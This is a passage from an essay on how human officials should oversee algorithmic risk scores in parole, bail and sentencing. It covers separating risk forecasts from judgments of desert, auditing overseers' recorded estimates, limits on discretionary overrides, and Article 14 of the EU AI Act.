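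Green considers two reasons for wanting officials to depart from an algorithm's advice, and they closely match the error-correction and added-values accounts. If policymakers distrust the algorithm's accuracy, they hope officials will catch its mistakes, but officials usually make the results worse. If the algorithm leaves out something essential, they hope officials will add it, but people give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasizes, as Green and Chen's experiment found. In the second case, Green recommends adding the missing consideration to the algorithm or no longer using the algorithm.

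The bail evidence supports the first claim well. The second claim is too strong, because Virginia's judges still gave young defendants shorter sentences after the state introduced the tool, though they may have given youth less weight than before. Officials without a score may also balance aims badly, so decisions made with a score should be compared with those the same officials would make without one. Green wants experiments with practitioners to make that comparison before an agency adopts a tool, followed by public approval of the agency's written case for it.

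Courts can make the problem worse by praising discretion without defining it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing because they remained free to disagree with it. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed it without the scores. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence has no use. A clearer mandate would let the score change the judge's estimate of risk and have the judge base the punishment for the crime on other evidence.

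### Writing the values into the rule

Green's remedy resembles the federal parole grid, which fixed in advance how many months a serious crime added. Baum and Laux would call the people who set such limits anticipatory overseers, if they look at how the system works in practice and revise the limits. A sentencing commission is better suited to this work than a panel deciding one prisoner's case.

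A rule can treat very different crimes alike, though, as Alabama's original form did. Officials can also rewrite the rule to fit their habits, as Alabama's board seems to have done in 2025. Keeping risk and seriousness on separate axes helps with both problems, because it lets overseers see which value the rule has counted and outsiders see which one has changed.

### Giving risk and values to separate bodies

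In England and Wales, the judge deals with punishment and the Parole Board with risk, so each has its own question and can defend its answer. This division is the clearest protection against double counting, and it prevents decision-makers from using a judgment about what an offender deserves to cover for an unreliable forecast.

The weakness is that some relevant facts appear only after the first body has finished. A prisoner may become terminally ill, or new evidence of harm to the victim may emerge. A judge can't weigh these facts at sentencing, and a board limited to risk can't consider them except as they bear on risk. Michigan's exception for harm that nobody could have proved at sentencing solves part of this problem, and a similar exception for illness would solve another part.

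Separate bodies can also interfere with each other. When English ministers kept people out of open prisons, they deprived the Parole Board of evidence. If a second reviewer can only block releases, legislators should treat that power as a lower risk threshold.

### Allowing added values only towards leniency

A legislature could let a parole board refuse release only because of risk, but allow it to release someone above the risk threshold because of youth, illness or another listed reason. The case for this asymmetry depends partly on what the minimum term represents. If it is all the punishment the person deserves, the state has no further claim to punish, but it may still choose to be merciful. The argument is weaker if the person may deserve more than the minimum.

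Leniency is also easier to check, because people can later see whether somebody released out of mercy reoffended.

However, a board that is lenient towards one group treats everyone else more harshly by comparison. If it releases sick white prisoners and keeps equally sick Black prisoners, it discriminates even though every departure favors the prisoner. A prisoner released out of mercy may also harm someone. A legislature could limit that danger by letting boards raise the threshold for mercy from, say, 10% to 20%, but no further. Boards may still use the power rarely because they fear blame.

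These designs can be combined. For a parole board that sees prisoners after a judge has set a full minimum term, the cases support a published risk threshold as the ordinary ground for refusal, a short list of non-predictive reasons for release, and a narrow exception for grave harm that came to light after sentencing. A sentencing judge needs a wider mandate because nobody else has decided what the defendant deserves. If an old sentence left the amount of punishment open, the board should set a definite further term once, instead of citing the same crime at every hearing.

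### A record in two parts

Any of these mandates would be easier to enforce if overseers had to record the forecast separately from their other reasons. Each board member would first write down the score, their own estimate of the same outcome over the same period, and the fact that explains any difference. Comparing the member's estimate with the threshold would give a provisional decision. The member would then give any non-predictive reason for deciding otherwise, name the rule that permits it, and state whether the sentence or guideline already accounts for it.

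Take the prisoner from the first example, who had a score of 6% against a threshold of 10%. The four possible causes of the refusal would produce these records:

| Cause of the refusal | Part one: risk | Part two: other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | 15%, because of a letter about rejoining a gang | Blank |
| Mistaken belief | 15%, because of a letter the member misread | Blank |
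| Different threshold | 6% | Blank, so the refusal has no permitted reason |
| Seriousness | 6% | Seriousness, if the mandate allows it |

An honest record lets a reader distinguish the stricter threshold from the concern about seriousness, which nobody could do from the refusal alone. It doesn't show whether the overseer had private information or a mistaken belief. A reviewer who reads the letter may be able to tell, and outcomes over many cases can help.

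### What outcomes can test

Outcome data can test the first part of the record. Suppose a board's members revise the risk estimates for 100 people from a score of 12% each to 6%, and the board releases them all. If the members are right, about 6 will reoffend, and if the score is right, about 12 will. A result of 7 would favor the members, but 7 or fewer would still reoffend about 8% of the time if everyone's true risk were 12%. An auditor would need several hundred such cases to judge a board with much confidence, and few individual members would ever have that many.

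Upward revisions are harder to test because most of them lead to refusal, but some do not. A member who raises an estimate from 3% to 8% still releases the prisoner, so an auditor can check whether such prisoners reoffend at a rate closer to 3% or 8%. If the member exaggerates these smaller risks, the auditor has reason to doubt the member's larger revisions too.

Disagreement within a panel provides another test. If one member votes against release because they put the risk at 15%, and the others outvote them, the prisoner goes free and the dissenter's estimate can be checked against what happens. This is a good reason to make members record their estimates separately, before they discuss the case. Louisiana's unanimity rule prevents this test, because a single dissent blocks release. Outvoted forecasts aren't a random sample, because they come only from cases where the majority disagreed,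 but they are better than no evidence about refusals.

No outcome can test the second part. If a board refuses to release a murderer because of the crime, learning that the murderer would never have reoffended wouldn't refute the reason, because the board didn't rely on danger. Reviewers have to check whether the mandate permits the reason, whether the facts behind it are true, whether somebody has already counted it, and whether the board applies it to everyone it covers. The last check needs many cases, because a judge reading one file can't see whether white prisoners with the same history were released.

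Data can still help measure the trade-off in the second part. The original weights were 10 for a serious reoffence and 1 for continued detention. If a board refuses 50 people because of their crimes, and their risk is accurately put at 6%, it imposes 50 units of detention and prevents an expected 3 reoffences, worth 30 units. For the refusals to make sense, the board's concern for seriousness must be worth at least the remaining 20 units, or 0.4 for each prisoner. Knowing this figure, legislators could decide whether the trade-off is reasonable or outrageous.

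### How overseers could game the record

A member who wants more punishment could write 11% in the first part and leave the second blank. An auditor should look for estimates that cluster just above the threshold, and for upward revisions that track the seriousness of the old crime but don't help predict outcomes. A careful member could avoid the cluster by writing 17% or 23%. Requiring a specific new fact for a large revision would make this harder, but members may then find such a fact in every file, much as Dawes and colleagues found that experts see too many "broken leg" exceptions to a formula.

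Under a wider mandate, members could use the opposite trick of copying the score into the first part and relying on the seriousness of the offense in the second, as New York's *Foy* ruling allows. Requiring both parts for every decision, including releases, would at least record the forecast they accepted. Members could also decide first and fill in the form afterwards. To limit this, the board could ask for a preliminary estimate before showing them the score, and lock each estimate before they enter other reasons. Green cites experiments in which asking people to decide before seeing an algorithm's advice improved the results. This won't help much if members already know from the file how they want to vote.

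Scrutiny can also make overseers follow the score too closely. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who fears an audit or a backlash after wrongly departing from a recommendation. Suppose detaining a harmless person does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 9. The best threshold for detention is then a risk of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the overseer also faces a personal penalty of 10 when someone released against advice reoffends, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5%, in cases where the recommendation is to detain. If wrongly detaining someone against advice adds a penalty of 1, the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 9), or about 18%, in cases where the recommendation is to release.

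In parole, the penalty for a bad release is likely to be much larger than the penalty for a needless refusal, because bad releases make news and needless refusals rarely do. Requiring reasons only for departures adds to the pressure to follow the score, while requiring them in every case would mostly remove that added pressure. McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. This is a reasonable defence of Alabama's neutral band, provided the board still has to record its forecast and reasons for the people in it.

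The board shouldn't audit its own records. Baum and Laux note that someone who must act in every case may lack the distance to oversee the process. They recommend that a separate person or body look for patterns across decisions, and that the system show where the official's judgment differs from independent benchmarks.

### Limiting the number of departures

Rationing departures would be a simpler way to discourage weak ones. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model an official who has a fixed number of overrides and sees how much good each one would do. The official should use an override only if the gain exceeds the value of saving it for later.

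With one override and two cases, saving the override for the second case is worth the average gain expected there. Suppose an override would gain nothing in half of all cases, 1 unit in a quarter of them, and 7 units in the remaining quarter. The average is 2, so in the first case the official should pass up a gain of 1 but take a gain of 7. Officials should save overrides when rare cases offer very large gains, and use them earlier when gains are all similar. Measuring every gain in different units doesn't change how often officials should depart from the score.

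The researchers compared this model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers sometimes depart from the usual assignment of households to shelter or transitional housing. Departures towards a type of help were more common when places in it had recently opened. They were also most frequent on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that.

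Rationing departures might stop a parole board from treating every unusual fact as a reason to override the score. But housing places are scarce, and there is no comparable limit on how many prisoners a board can assess correctly. A prisoner could stay in prison because the board had used up its departures for the year. The model also assumes that the official can see the gain from each override, and most of the bail judges could not. It is better to review a board that departs often than to set a fixed limit, because a board with a bad score may need to depart often.

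### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a general mandate for people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes some uses in law enforcement and the courts. A computerized parole score would probably belong in that category, while a worksheet that an official adds up by hand might not count as AI. The article requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, including by disregarding or reversing an output, but it does not list the reasons that would justify doing so.

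The article's stated aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Crootof and colleagues, writing about the 2021 draft, saw this as a mixture of corrective and dignitary goals. Baum and Laux read the article as requiring a switch, meaning someone prepared and able to intervene to reduce risks that the AI creates. A judge who approves every score without thinking is a gate but doesn't meet that standard. Baum and Laux contrast the article with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and, as worded, depends only on whether a human took part.

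Article 14 therefore mainly requires overseers to correct errors, though it also requires them to protect rights, which is a value. It gives little support to an overseer who accepts a low score but refuses release because of the crime or public opinion, since neither is a risk that the AI created. It doesn't forbid such a refusal, so national sentencing and parole law has to determine whether it is allowed. Releasing somebody to protect their liberty or dignity fits the article's aim better, but that aim also includes the safety of potential victims.

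Xu treats Article 14 as a duty to hand every decision to a human, and proves that this makes some decisions worse whenever the human's threshold differs from the official one and the human's information is imperfect. Baum and Laux read the duty more narrowly, because an overseer can intervene without deciding every case. Xu's warning still applies when an overseer does intervene, but a mandate that states the threshold would reduce the gap between the overseer's threshold and the official one.

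None of this binds parole boards or courts yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including those in law enforcement and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. By October only one, on quality management, had been published. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. National legislatures could use that time to decide which reasons, besides a better forecast, an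 overseer may give for departing from a score.
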